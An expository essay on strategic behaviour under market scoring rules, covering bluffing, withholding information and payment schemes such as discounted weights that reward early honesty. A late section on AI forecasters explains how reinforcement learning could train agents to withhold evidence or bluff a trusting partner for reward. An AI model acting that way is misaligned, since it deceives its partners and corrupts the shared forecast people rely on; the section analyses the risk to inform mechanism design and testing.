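The economist Robin Hanson proposed the *market scoring rule* in 2003. A sponsor posts an opening forecast, and forecasters take turns either leaving the current figure alone or replacing it. After the outcome x, a forecaster who moved the figure from p′ to p receives

S(p, x) − S(p′, x),

where S is a proper scoring rule. Anyone who improves the forecast earns money and anyone who worsens it pays. Forecasters can't change the score of the figure they inherited, so someone with a single turn does best by stating their belief, as under an ordinary proper score.

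Sponsors like the rule because it is cheap. The scores of the intermediate forecasts cancel, so the sponsor pays only for the improvement of the last forecast over the first, however many people take part. Repeating the current figure earns nothing, so people with no information have no reason to join. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, reports that companies including Ford and General Electric have run internal markets on this rule. He also explains that the rule covers markets in which an automated dealer buys and sells shares at a price that moves with each trade.

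Forecasters may have a reason to be dishonest when they will get a second turn. Researchers study this in the smallest game where it can happen, in which Alice forecasts, then Bob, then Alice again, before the outcome is known. Each starts with a private signal. Bob has only one turn and Alice's second turn is her last, so both forecast honestly on those turns, and only Alice's first forecast may be dishonest. Larger games raise the same question, and Ban analyzes them by treating everyone who forecasts between two of Alice's turns as a single Bob who holds all their information.

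### Two small games

Both games below use the log score in base 2, so the gains are in bits. A forecaster who raises the probability of what happened from 50 to 100 per cent gains one bit.

In the first game, Alice and Bob each hold a private bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the event happens only if both bits are 1. The opening forecast is 25 per cent. If Alice is honest, she reports zero when her bit is 0 and 50 per cent when it is 1, and she earns 0.311 bits on average. Bob then resolves the remaining uncertainty and earns 0.5 bits on average, leaving nothing for Alice to earn on her second turn.

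If Alice instead leaves the forecast at 25 per cent, and Bob infers nothing from that, he takes the first speaker's position and earns the 0.311. Alice can then work out the answer from his report, and she earns the 0.5.

Bob is right to infer nothing from Alice's silence if she stays silent whichever bit she holds, but taking her reports at face value would be a serious mistake. Suppose her bit is 0, so she knows the event won't happen, but she reports 50 per cent and loses 0.585 bits. Half the time Bob's bit is 1, and he concludes that the event is certain. If the rules keep all forecasts between 0.1 and 99.9 per cent, she then gains almost 10 bits by correcting him. Averaged over Bob's two possible bits, the bluff gains her a net 4.4 bits or so, compared with about 0.4 for an honest report. Without the limits on forecasts, her expected gain from bluffing would be infinite.

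In the second game, the event is a fair coin toss and each player gets an independent hint that is right 80 per cent of the time. An honest Alice moves the forecast from 50 to 80 or 20 per cent and earns 0.278 bits on average. Bob then moves it to 94 or 6 per cent if his hint agrees with hers, or back to 50 if it doesn't, and earns 0.182 on average. If Alice stayed silent on her first turn, she would earn 0.182 and Bob 0.278, so she does better by speaking. Bluffing is worse than silence, even if Bob believes her. If she reports 20 per cent when she believes 80, she loses 0.92 bits on the first turn and recovers only 0.81 on the last.

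| Game | Alice's first forecast | Alice, turn 1 | Bob, turn 2 | Alice, turn 3 | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits must be 1 | Honest | 0.311 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.311 |
| Both bits must be 1 | Silent | 0 | 0.311 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Coin with two hints | Honest | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0 | 0.278 |
| Coin with two hints | Silent | 0 | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.182 |

### Leaving Bob as little as possible

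Within each game, the gains in the three turns add up to the same total whether Alice speaks or not: 0.811 bits in the first game and 0.460 in the second. Ban's first theorem generalises this. Call the opening forecast p₀ and the three later ones p₁, p₂ and p₃. Alice and Bob together receive

[S(p₁) − S(p₀)] + [S(p₂) − S(p₁)] + [S(p₃) − S(p₂)] = S(p₃) − S(p₀).

The opening forecast is fixed, and the last one is Alice's honest forecast from both signals, which is the same whatever she reported at first. Her first report therefore only affects how a fixed sum is divided between her and Bob, so she earns the most by making the report that leaves Bob the least. The proof assumes that Bob is honest and believes Alice's first report is honest. It also assumes that she can work out his signal from his forecast, even when she has misled him.

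Alice's continuation value V is what she expects to earn on her last turn, and it increases as Bob's forecast gets worse. Bob forecasts best when he knows Alice's true signal, so V is lowest when she is honest. With signals that vary smoothly, V has zero slope at that point and rises on both sides, so a check of the slope would find no incentive to misreport. Honesty is still worse than any small lie if V curves upwards faster than the expected score of her first report curves downwards. Otherwise, small lies reduce her total expected earnings, and the designer may have nothing to repair.

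### Substitutes and complements

The two games differ in how much Bob's information is worth once Alice's is known. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) illustrates the difference with a commuter deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are *substitutes*, because each is worth less to someone who already has the other. Temperature and dew point are *complements*, because neither is much use on its own for predicting rain, but rain is likely when the two are close.

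To make this exact, write G(A) for the expected score of someone who knows signal A and forecasts honestly. Learning B as well is then worth G(A, B) − G(A). The signals are substitutes if

G(A′, B) − G(A′) ≥ G(A, B) − G(A)

for every degraded version A′ of Alice's signal, and likewise with the players' roles reversed. A degraded version is one with some detail removed or some noise added. For complements, the inequality points the other way. The left side is what Bob can earn after Alice has revealed only A′, and the right side is what he can earn after she has revealed everything. So when the signals are substitutes, full disclosure leaves Bob the least.

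The definition has to cover partial disclosure because a signal can contain both substitutes and complements. Chen and Waggoner construct a case in which both players hold the same useful bit, and each also holds half of a puzzle that can be solved only with both halves. If the shared bit is worth slightly more points than the puzzle, a definition that compared only full disclosure with silence would class the signals as substitutes, even though Alice would still have a reason to hold back her half of the puzzle.

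They prove that with strict substitutes every equilibrium is "all-rush", meaning that players reveal what they know at their first opportunity, or at least before the next newcomer can speak. (In an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others'.) With strict complements, players delay as long as they can. Both results have a converse. For instance, if signals are not substitutes, then for some order of turns it is not an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly right away. The theorems hold for any number of players, but they assume that different signals lead to different forecasts, so that players can infer each other's signals from their reports.

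The best-known sufficient condition for signals to be substitutes comes from a 2010 paper by Yiling Chen, Stanko Dimitrov and others. As Ban recounts, the paper shows that signals are substitutes under the log score whenever they are independent given the outcome. The two hints about the coin meet this condition because, given how the coin landed, one hint being wrong doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong. The two private bits don't meet it, because if the event didn't happen and Alice's bit was 1, Bob's must have been 0.

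This guarantee does not extend to the Brier score. Suppose two hints are each right 80 per cent of the time, as before, but the event has a prior chance of only 1 per cent. Under the log score, the first speaker earns slightly more than the second (0.0118 bits against 0.0115). Under the Brier score, the first speaker earns 0.00022 and the second 0.00061, so Alice would nearly triple her reward by waiting, provided Bob reads nothing into her silence. The first positive hint moves the forecast only from 1 to about 4 per cent, which the Brier score rewards very little, while the second moves it from 4 to 14. For the fair coin, being honest early earns more under both rules. A designer who asks several forecasters about unlikely events therefore has a reason to prefer the log score, one that doesn't arise with a single forecaster.

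Chen and Waggoner found that a designer cannot, in general, count on finding a scoring rule that makes the forecasters' signals substitutes. They also found that, except in trivial cases, no signals are substitutes under every rule.

### Signals with normally distributed errors

Ban's own classification covers forecasts of a number, such as a company's earnings. Alice and Bob each see a signal equal to the true value plus an error. The errors follow a normal distribution, and each forecast is a full bell curve. The correlation ρ between the two errors is then enough to describe how the signals are related.

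Under the log score, Alice's loss from lying on her first turn and her later gain from correcting Bob both grow with the square of the lie's size, so either every lie raises her total score or none does. If the two signals are equally accurate and the players share no prior information, honesty is best whenever ρ is at least −0.5. Under Ban's formula, honesty is best for ρ from −0.37 to 0.50 when Bob's errors are typically twice as large as Alice's, and from −0.59 to 0.84 when hers are twice as large as his.

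The signals are complements at both ends of the range, for different reasons. When errors are strongly negatively correlated, they cancel, so two signals together are far more accurate than either alone. Ban's expert, who stayed quiet on Sunday because two opposite errors would have revealed the exact answer, is the extreme case. At the other end, if Bob's signal is noisier than Alice's and ρ exceeds the ratio of her typical error to his, the best combined estimate gives his signal a negative weight. A high reading from Bob mostly shows that the error they share was high, so it complements Alice's signal by helping to correct it.

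Shared prior information narrows the range. If the signals are equally accurate and the public prior is as precise as each signal, the lower limit rises from −0.5 to about −0.27. The limit approaches zero as the prior becomes very precise.

Ban finds that honesty is never Alice's best response under the quadratic score, the form of the Brier score used for bell curves. A big enough lie always improves her total score, even where small lies don't. The quadratic score limits how much she can lose with an absurd first forecast, because once a curve is far from the truth, moving it further away barely worsens its score. Bob believes her forecast and combines it with his own signal, which produces a narrower curve that is also in the wrong place. A narrower curve can lose more, and Alice gains what Bob loses when she corrects him.

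This result depends heavily on Bob's trust, and much of the profit would disappear if he grew suspicious of forecasts far from the opening figure. It also doesn't carry over directly to yes-or-no questions, where the Brier score did reward early honesty about the fair coin. *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions* (2017), which studies normally distributed information that changes over time, explains why such results may not transfer. In a yes-or-no forecast, the stated probability p also fixes the variance, p(1 − p), whereas a normal distribution's mean and variance can vary separately.

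### Working out what Alice will do

Many pairs of signals are neither substitutes nor complements, and Alice may then disclose only part of what she knows. Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion*, show how to find what she discloses by treating her first turn as a problem in *Bayesian persuasion*. In that theory, a sender chooses in advance how its messages will depend on what it knows, and a receiver who understands the scheme acts on the message. Alice is the sender, and she wants the scheme that minimizes Bob's expected gain.

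The game with two bits shows how this works. Let w be the probability Bob gives to Alice's bit being 1 after he sees her report. The current forecast is then w/2, since his own bit is still a toss-up from the outside. Write h(p) for the expected log loss of an honest forecast p, which is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Before Bob speaks the expected loss is h(w/2). Half the time his bit is 0 and the loss falls to zero, and half the time it is 1 and he reports w. His expected gain is therefore

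h(w/2) − h(w)/2.

This equals 0 at w = 0, 0.311 at w = 0.5 and 1 at w = 1. Alice can spread w out, but she can't change its average of 0.5 because Bob understands her scheme. Full disclosure sends w to 0 or 1 and gives Bob 0.5 on average. A vaguer report that sends w to 0.25 or 0.75 gives him 0.343 on average, and silence gives him 0.311. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so any disclosure helps Bob and silence is Alice's best scheme.

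In the coin game, Bob's expected gain is 0.278 when the forecast is 50 per cent and 0.182 when it is 20 or 80 per cent. The curve of his expected gain against the forecast bends downwards, so Alice discloses everything. In games where the curve bends downwards in some places and upwards in others, her best scheme can be to reveal some facts and obscure others, sometimes by choosing her report partly at random.

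Alice can't commit to a scheme in advance in a real market, but Anunrojwong and colleagues prove that this hardly matters. To any desired precision, the market has an approximate equilibrium in which Alice plays almost exactly the scheme she would have committed to. If Bob expected her to use a worse scheme, she would gain by switching to the better one, and gain further because Bob would misread her reports.

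Their algorithms efficiently find a nearly optimal scheme if Alice has few possible signals, or if Bob has few possible signals and there are few possible outcomes. For scoring rules whose expected score is piecewise linear, they can also test exactly whether two signals are substitutes, complements or neither, and this test is efficient if Bob has few possible signals. These results cover two players and three turns, and the designer has to know the joint probabilities of both signals and the outcome. For markets in general, *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) still describes strategic behaviour as "not fully understood".

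Anunrojwong and colleagues also show that, in equilibrium, Alice's first report can always be taken to equal the probability of the event given that report. So her reports are well calibrated even when she is hiding what she knows. In the game with two bits, a silent Alice leaves the forecast at 25 per cent every time, and the event happens 25 per cent of the time. Her actual belief is always either zero or 50 per cent, but an auditor who measured only her calibration error would not detect that she was withholding it.

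### Reaching the truth in the end

The final forecast can still be right despite this. After three turns of the two-bit game, Alice's last forecast is correct whether or not she was silent on the first. Ostrovsky proves a much more general result for any finite number of traders who take infinitely many turns within a limited period. They forecast the value of a security, which is a claim whose payoff depends on the outcome, such as one that pays 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise. If the security is *separable*, the forecast converges in every equilibrium to the value that someone with all the traders' information would give. The theorem holds under any strictly proper scoring rule and doesn't require signals to be independent.

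Separability excludes one kind of deadlock, in which all the traders agree on a value that their combined information would show to be wrong. Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan (2012), in *Designing Informative Securities*, give an example with a presidential candidate. An Iowa caucus-goer knows whether the candidate will win Iowa. An analyst in Washington knows whether the national result will match the Iowa result, but not what either will be. Together they could work out whether the candidate will become president, but each alone puts the chances at 50 per cent, whatever their information is. Even if both report honestly, they can repeat this figure forever and learn nothing.

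A security is separable if no prior distribution over the possible states can produce such a deadlock. Any security that pays out in exactly one state of the world is separable. The event in the two-bit game is an example, since it happens only when both bits are 1. A security is also separable if its value rises steadily with the sum of the traders' signals, as in the example of the two hints about the coin.

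Ostrovsky's proof uses a hypothetical outsider who knows everyone's strategy and watches the forecasts but has no private information. The outsider's probabilities can't drift in a predictable direction, and they lie between 0 and 1, so by a standard theorem they eventually settle. If they settled while two different values of the security were still possible, separability would guarantee that some trader could expect a profit from revising the forecast, and that this profit would not shrink towards zero in later rounds. A trader who kept passing up that profit would not be playing a best response, so the probabilities can't settle this way in equilibrium.

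The theorem does not establish how quickly traders pool their information. Ostrovsky reports a result by Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami for traders with independent signals, an endless series of turns and the log score. In that setting, honest reporting every time is generally not an equilibrium, and no equilibrium guarantees that all uncertainty disappears after a finite number of turns. Traders can always hold information back for a later turn. Chen and colleagues add that separability is also the condition under which honest, myopic traders pool everything they know, and that they do so in finitely many rounds. Strategic behaviour therefore delays the pooling, which is a problem for someone who has to act on the forecast in March because the question resolves in June.

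The organizer of a forecasting scheme can break the Iowa deadlock by adding a second market, on the caucus. The caucus-goer trades there first, and the analyst uses that price to forecast the national result. But Chen and colleagues show that guaranteeing this approach works, whatever the traders know, can require almost half as many securities as there are possible states of the world, even when the organizer cares about only one event.

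Ostrovsky's guarantee is also fragile. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, point out that a small change in what traders privately know can destroy separability. In their model, the problem shrinks if traders can buy further signals in every period, and nearly all securities pool traders' information once the signals are cheap enough. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019), in *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity*, show that even separable securities can fail to pool information when some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike ambiguity. The sponsor's opening forecast can then affect how much information the market pools, and their experiment with prediction markets supported this.

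### What people do

In *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Jian and Sami (2012) tested some of these predictions in laboratory markets that used market scoring rules. They varied whether participants' information was complementary or substitutable, and whether participants traded in a fixed order or whenever they liked.

As the theory predicts, people in markets with a fixed order delayed more when their information was complementary, and the market pooled it more slowly. They did not bluff more. With free timing, the theory's predictions failed. Markets with a fixed order were also more accurate than those with free timing. Whether people stated probabilities or traded shares made no significant difference.

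The gap between delaying and bluffing is plausible. Delaying takes no skill and risks little, while a bluffer accepts a certain loss now and has to predict how someone else will interpret the lie. This explanation is a guess, though, and bluffing might be much easier for a program that can simulate its opponent than it was for the people in the experiment.

### Forecasters that are AI models

A developer might have several AI agents edit one estimate in turn and reward each edit by how much it improves the estimate. The arithmetic of the Alice-Bob-Alice game still applies, because it depends only on the payments. If reinforcement learning adds up an agent's rewards over both of its turns, an agent in the two-bit game would learn to prefer silence to honesty unless training discounted the second reward to less than about 62 per cent of its value. Treating each turn as a separate episode removes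 that incentive from the training signal, though an agent may still care about later turns for reasons unrelated to this training.

How a developer divides the evidence among agents also matters. Two agents that read the same articles have information that is close to substitutable, so the first to report earns nearly all the reward. A developer who assigns the polls to one agent and the electoral rules to another may unintentionally make their information complementary. Such specialisation is often the whole reason for using several agents.

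It is less clear whether the equilibrium results apply. Most assume that the players start from a prior they all know. In a market this can be the opening forecast, but Ban warns that forecasters may also share information without knowing it. Two people might rely on the same newspaper article, each unaware that the other has read it. Language models trained on much of the same text are in this position with almost every question. If an agent can't tell how much of another's forecast repeats its own evidence, it can't work out what that forecast adds or how a lie would affect it.

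The theory's predictions also depend on how the signals are related, and signals are unlikely to be independent given the outcome, which would be the convenient case. *The Structure of Signals* (Wellman, Hong and Page, 2012) distinguishes *generated* signals, such as noisy measurements of the outcome, from *interpreted* ones, which are predictions based on some of the facts that bring the outcome about. Models that read the news produce interpreted signals. The paper cites an earlier proof by Hong and Page that interpreted yes-or-no signals are almost never independent given the outcome. Independence would essentially require each forecaster to see every relevant fact except one, with a different fact missing for each forecaster. Dependence does not by itself make signals complements, and in Ban's model equally accurate forecasters stay honest under any positive correlation below 1. But without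 independence, the designer loses the guarantee and has to examine the particular signals.

Two more assumptions look doubtful for agents that can search the web. Chen and Waggoner assume that players receive all their information at the start, but an agent may find a new article between its turns. That can weaken the case for waiting, because an agent has little reason to withhold information that Bob is about to find himself. They also assume that players communicate only through their forecasts, but AI agents usually give reasons too. An agent that explains its forecast truthfully reveals its signal, even when others couldn't have inferred it from the forecast alone. To withhold the signal, the agent would have to leave things out of its explanation as well.

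The most important assumption is that Bob understands what Alice is doing. In equilibrium he allows for her strategy, so she can keep information from him but can't fool him on average. An AI agent that treats the current figure as an honest estimate can be fooled on average. If a developer trained Alice against a frozen, trusting Bob in the two-bit game, training would reward the bluff, which earns 4.4 bits, far more strongly than silence. Rewarding later revisions less, or rewarding everyone for the final forecast, changes what Alice gains from withholding or bluffing. Experiments with AI traders can test whether current models do either in such games without being trained to.

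## Choosing payments that make early honesty worthwhile

Under a market scoring rule, Alice can profit by correcting Bob's mistakes, so a sponsor who wants her to be honest on her first turn has to change the payments. Ban uses four standards to judge such changes. A rule is truthful if honesty is each forecaster's best response when the others are honest. It brings full disclosure if everyone forecasts at least once after receiving their last signal. It is prompt if forecasters strictly prefer to report at the first opportunity. Its expense is bounded if the sponsor's expected payment stays below a fixed limit, however many people take part.

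| Payment rule | Truthful | Full disclosure | Prompt | Bounded expense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary market scoring rule | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Everyone gets the final forecast's score | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Each forecaster gets its lowest single gain | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Earlier forecasts carry more weight | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Weighting earlier forecasts more heavily does well on this score card, but it seems a less obvious choice given how steep the weights have to be.

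### Paying everyone for the final forecast

The simplest fix is to give every participant the score of the last forecast. Alice then gains nothing when Bob does badly, because any error left in the final forecast lowers her score too. If the others are honest, her honesty leads to a final forecast based on everyone's information, and no other forecast has a higher expected score under a proper scoring rule.

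The incentive is weak, though. In the two-bit game, where the event happens only if Alice's bit and Bob's bit are both 1, Alice could stay silent or even lie on her first turn without lowering her payment, as long as she corrected the forecast on her last turn. A sponsor who needs the answer early could instead score the forecast after each turn and pay every participant the sum of those scores. Alice's silence on her first turn would then lower every participant's payment by 0.81 bits on average, 0.31 because the first forecast would be worse and 0.50 because Bob's would be.

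Neither version deters free riders, because someone who knows nothing can repeat the current figure and collect the same reward as the experts. If the sponsor pays for the final forecast's improvement on the opening one, Alice and Bob would each earn 0.81 bits in the two-bit game, so the sponsor would pay 1.62 bits for information that an ordinary market buys for 0.81. A hundred onlookers repeating the figure would raise the total to about 83 bits. Ban points out that refusing to pay for repetition makes things worse, because uninformed forecasters would then nudge the figure to look as if they knew something.

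Conitzer (2012), in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*, had already analysed a group payment of this kind and found a way to remove the free riders. In his model, forecasters hand over their information itself, all at once, and the sponsor works out the probability from a known prior. His *pivotal* payment to Alice is

S(forecast from everyone's information) − S(forecast from everyone's except hers).

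Her report can't change the second term, so she has the same incentives as under the group payment, but she now earns nothing if her report adds nothing. Conitzer proves that if the others are honest, honesty is best even for someone who already knows everything they know.

The sponsor's cost depends on whether the agents' signals complement or overlap with each other. In the two-bit game, Alice and Bob would each earn 0.50 bits on average, so the sponsor pays 1.00 for information worth 0.81. In the game with two hints about a coin, they would each earn 0.18, so the sponsor pays 0.36 for information worth 0.46. Two agents that have read only the same article would earn nothing, since the forecast would be just as good if either one were removed. That saves money but gives neither agent a reason to read the article. Conitzer also considers paying each agent its average contribution over every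 order in which the agents could have joined. The payments then always add up to the value of the information, but an agent that learned the others' information would want to report it along with its own.

Conitzer thought it hard to imagine a mechanism that could turn arbitrary statements in ordinary language into a probability. His workaround was to split the participants into people who supply facts and people who turn those facts into probabilities. A language model can now do the second job. A developer could give it every agent's notes, record its forecast, and then run it again without Alice's notes to measure how much hers contributed. But the proof that agents do best by being honest assumes that the model's probabilities are correct. If the model overreacts to alarming language, Alice can earn more by adjusting her tone.

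Ban's objection to the whole approach is that experts often can't tell which part of their belief comes from private information. This is a smaller problem for AI agents, since a log of their searches shows what each one read, though not what it learned in training.

### Paying for one forecast only

Ban's second scheme gets Alice to forecast only once, without forbidding more forecasts, so that she can't bluff and then correct herself. It scores each of her forecasts by the improvement it brings, as usual, but pays her only the lowest of those scores. After her first forecast, another can lower her pay but never raise it, so she stops at one. With a single forecast, a proper score makes honesty her best strategy.

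If she can forecast only once and does so on Monday, the public never hears about anything important she learns on Thursday. She also has to choose when to make that forecast, which can be a hard problem. In the two-bit game, both players would rather speak second than first.

The rule also depends on knowing who is who. Someone with two accounts can bluff from one and correct from the other.

*Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (Ghoneim and Williamson, 2012) aims for a stronger guarantee, that honesty is best even when other forecasters are lying. Its market asks each forecaster for a private estimate that ignores what others have said, and for a final belief. One version scores Alice's last report against another forecaster's private estimate instead of the figure she replaced. Misleading Bob then gains her nothing, because his private estimate doesn't depend on what she says. But the payments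 no longer cancel from one forecaster to the next, so the sponsor's worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

Their most general version scores both of a forecaster's figures and pays the higher score. A forecaster who knows nothing can exploit this by entering 99.9 per cent as one figure and 0.1 per cent as the other. If everyone else's private estimate is 50 per cent, this earns almost a full bit whatever happens. Paying the sum of the two scores would prevent this. With AI agents, the developer can also ensure that the private estimate is private by asking for it before showing the agent anyone else's forecast.

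### Giving earlier forecasts more weight

The scheme that Ban prefers keeps the market scoring rule but multiplies each forecast's score by a weight k(t), which falls over time. A forecaster who replaces p′, made at time t′, with p at time t receives

k(t)S(p) − k(t′)S(p′).

The score must never be positive, or an honest forecaster could expect to lose money by taking part. The log score meets this condition.

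In the three-turn game, let k₁ be the weight on Alice's first forecast p₁ and k₂ the weight on Bob's forecast p₂. The only part of her total pay that depends on p₁ is

k₁S(p₁) − k₂S(p₂).

A misreport by Alice lowers the expected score of her first forecast by L₁ and that of Bob's forecast by L₂. She loses k₁L₁ and gains k₂L₂, so honesty is best for her if k₁/k₂ is at least L₂/L₁ for every misreport open to her. Ban states this condition in terms of the dates of Alice's two forecasts, but under these payments the later weight, k₂, applies to Bob's forecast, the one she replaces.

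Take the two-bit game with scores in bits, and suppose Alice's bit is 1, so she believes 50 per cent. An honest forecast has an expected score of −1. If she leaves the opening figure at 25 per cent, the expected score is

½ log₂(0.25) + ½ log₂(0.75) = −1.2075,

so L₁ is 0.2075. If she is honest, Bob knows the answer and scores 0. If she is silent and he infers nothing from it, he still scores 0 when his bit is 0, but when his bit is 1 he says 50 per cent, the event happens, and he scores −1. L₂ is therefore 0.5, and speaking up beats silence when

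k₁/k₂ > 0.5/0.2075 ≈ 2.41.

We can check this by setting k₂ to 1 and adding the two terms. When k₁ is 2.5, the total is −2.500 for honesty and −2.519 for silence, so honesty is slightly better. When k₁ is 2.3, the totals are −2.300 and −2.277, so silence is better. If Alice's bit is 0, she gains more by speaking, and a k₁/k₂ ratio of 1.2 is enough. The sponsor doesn't know her bit, so the weights have to work for the harder case, where it is 1. If each forecast's weight is a fixed fraction of the previous one's, that fraction must be below about 0.41.

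A ratio of 2.41 deters silence, but not every lie. If Alice's bit is 0, she can still mislead a trusting Bob by reporting 50 per cent. Preventing this requires a ratio of about 5 when the rules keep forecasts between 0.1 and 99.9 per cent, and no ratio is high enough without such limits.

Small distortions can be harder to deter than big lies. Suppose Alice's bit is 1 and she reports 49 per cent, which Bob takes to mean that her bit is probably but not certainly 1. She loses 0.0003 bits on her own forecast and later gains about 0.015 from his, so deterring her requires paying about 50 times as much per bit for the early forecast as for the later one. Bob would otherwise have forecast with certainty, where the log score is steep, so a small error lowers his score in proportion to the error's size, whereas a small error in Alice's forecast lowers hers only in proportion to its square. If Bob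 reads anything close to 50 per cent as a clear statement that her bit is 1, she gains nothing by shading her report.

Ban's guarantee therefore comes with conditions, chiefly that L₂/L₁ stays finite for every possible lie, large or small. It does so for signals with normally distributed errors unless the errors are perfectly correlated. When both signals are equally accurate and the players share no prior information, the condition under the log score simplifies to

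k₁/k₂ ≥ 1/(2(1 + ρ)),

where ρ is the correlation between the errors. At ρ = −0.5 equal weights are just enough. The required ratio rises to 5 at −0.9 and 50 at −0.99. At −1 no ratio works, which is the case of the expert who kept quiet on Sunday. Some finite ratio also works for the quadratic score, under which honesty was never Alice's best response.

The 2010 paper by Yiling Chen, Stanko Dimitrov and others had already proposed discounting, but in that version a single weight multiplies the whole payment, k(t)[S(p) − S(p′)]. Ban instead keeps each forecast at the weight of its own date, even when someone replaces it later. His payment is larger by

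[k(t′) − k(t)] × [−S(p′)],

which goes even to someone who merely repeats the current figure. This addition makes the intermediate payments cancel, as they do in an ordinary market, and Ban's proofs rely on the cancellation. He says the older version reduces bluffing without preventing it.

The contrast is hard to see in a game of only three turns. Under the older version, Alice compares k₁S(p₁) with k₃S(p₂), where k₃ is the weight on her last turn, so weights that fall steeply enough deter the same misreports. In endless games with independent signals, the known guarantee for the older version is that the shared forecast converges on the right answer, though players may bluff along the way. A discount factor in reinforcement learning works like the older version because it shrinks the entire later reward.

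### What the weights cost

Paying for repetition makes the scheme more expensive than an ordinary market. In the coin game, the two hints together are worth 0.46 bits, but the sponsor expects to pay 0.95 bits if the last forecast has a tenth of the opening forecast's weight. The expected payment can't exceed the opening forecast's expected loss multiplied by its weight, which is 1 bit in the coin game.

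Ban proves promptness for a fixed schedule of turns, but the result doesn't carry over to forecasters who choose their own timing. Suppose a lone forecaster believes 60 per cent, the opening figure is 50 per cent with a weight of 1, and nobody else is about to move. The forecaster earns 0.03 bits on average by reporting while the weight is still 1, but 0.51 by waiting until it has fallen to 0.5, because the lower weight shrinks the penalty for uncertainty. If it may report early and repeat the figure later, the two payments also add up to 0.51, so it is indifferent between reporting early and waiting.

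Weights that fall steeply also give later forecasters little reason to try. If each forecast counts for 0.4 of the one before, the tenth counts for about one four-thousandth of the first. The scores don't account for effort, but such a small reward would matter to a forecaster who has to pay for research, or for a model whose training depends on the size of the reward.

Ban offers some advice on this, which he admits is speculative. Lying pays only until others find out the same thing for themselves, so the weights need to fall quickly just after major news, when everyone is revising at once, and can stay level in quiet periods. Counting forecasts instead of hours does this automatically. The sponsor can also reset the weights from time to time without warning, so that nobody can plan a lie around the reset. (These weights are part of the payment rule. A forecaster's own impatience can cause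 distortions of its own when the date of the reward depends on the outcome.)

### Charging for the effect on everyone else

Economists have studied a broader version of this problem in *dynamic mechanism design*, where people receive private information over time and someone uses their reports to make a series of decisions. Each person's report affects others' later payoffs, and the person reporting will ignore that effect unless the payments include it.

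One solution is to pay each person the sum of everyone else's payoffs. Each then receives the group's total, counting their own payoff, and can do no better than help the group make the best decisions, which requires honest reports. Applied to the Alice-Bob-Alice game, this adds Bob's earnings to Alice's:

[S(p₁) − S(p₀)] + [S(p₃) − S(p₂)] + [S(p₂) − S(p₁)] = S(p₃) − S(p₀).

Apart from a fixed amount, this payment is the same as giving everyone the final forecast's score. That scheme isn't prompt because p₁ has dropped out of the sum.

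*An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2013) shows how to make early honesty worthwhile without outside money. Its balanced team mechanism pays each person the amount by which their latest report changes everyone else's expected total payoff, and the others fund the payment. When reports are honest, good and bad surprises average out, so the expected payment is zero. The people funding it therefore can't expect to gain by changing their own reports to avoid paying.

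*The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) charges each person for the loss they cause others. The following example comes from their later survey, *Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2017), with illustrative numbers added. Carol and Dan both want a machine that only one of them can use, once, either now or next year. It is worth 50 to Carol in either year. Dan will find out next year whether it is worth 100 to him or nothing, and only he knows that the chance of 100 is 40 per cent. A payoff next year counts for 0.9 of the same payoff now. Giving Carol the machine now is worth 50. If they wait, Dan can have it if it is worth 100 to him, and Carol can have it otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50) = 63, so they should wait.

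The mechanism charges Dan 5 today, because the delay reduces Carol's 50 to 45, and another 50 next year if he takes the machine from her. His expected gain is −5 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 50 = 13, which equals what his presence adds to the total. If his true chance were 5 per cent, claiming 40 per cent would cost him 5 today for an expected return of 2.25. Because he pays for what his forecast does to Carol, he does best to state his real probability, even though the mechanism uses no scoring rule. Bergemann and Välimäki prove that honesty is best at every stage, whatever has happened before, and that nobody ever does better by leaving.

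In *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014) derive a general formula for how a person's expected payoff must change with their current information in any truthful scheme. The one-round version is familiar from scoring rules. Under the Brier reward, an honest forecaster with belief q expects −q(1 − q), which changes at the rate 2q − 1, the difference between its reward if the event happens and its reward if it doesn't. With several rounds, the formula adds the effect of present information on later information, which Pavan and colleagues call an impulse response. A forecaster one point more confident on Monday expects, on average, to be one point more confident on Friday, so the payments must also account for the value of Monday's information on Friday. Satisfying the formula is necessary for honesty but doesn't guarantee it.

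These mechanisms rest on assumptions that don't fit forecasting well. The standard versions need *private values*, meaning that what Bob knows doesn't affect what a decision is worth to Alice. In a shared forecast it does, because Bob's evidence changes the score she should expect. The mechanism in *Efficient dynamic mechanisms with interdependent valuations* (He and Li, 2016) fits forecasting better. It pays each person according to the payoffs that the others actually received, not the payoffs implied by their reports. A forecasting sponsor can do this too, because everyone's score is known once the question resolves. But He and Li also assume that one person's information isn't directly informative about another's, whereas forecasters' signals are related because they concern the same event. Ban and Conitzer's direct proofs for the group payment don't need that assumption.

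### What plays the part of money

All these schemes also assume that the sponsor can move payments freely between participants, that participants take payments at face value, and that the sponsor keeps to the rules announced at the start. Bergemann and Välimäki assume full commitment to those rules throughout their survey, and note that much less is known when participants are risk-averse or can't be made to pay.

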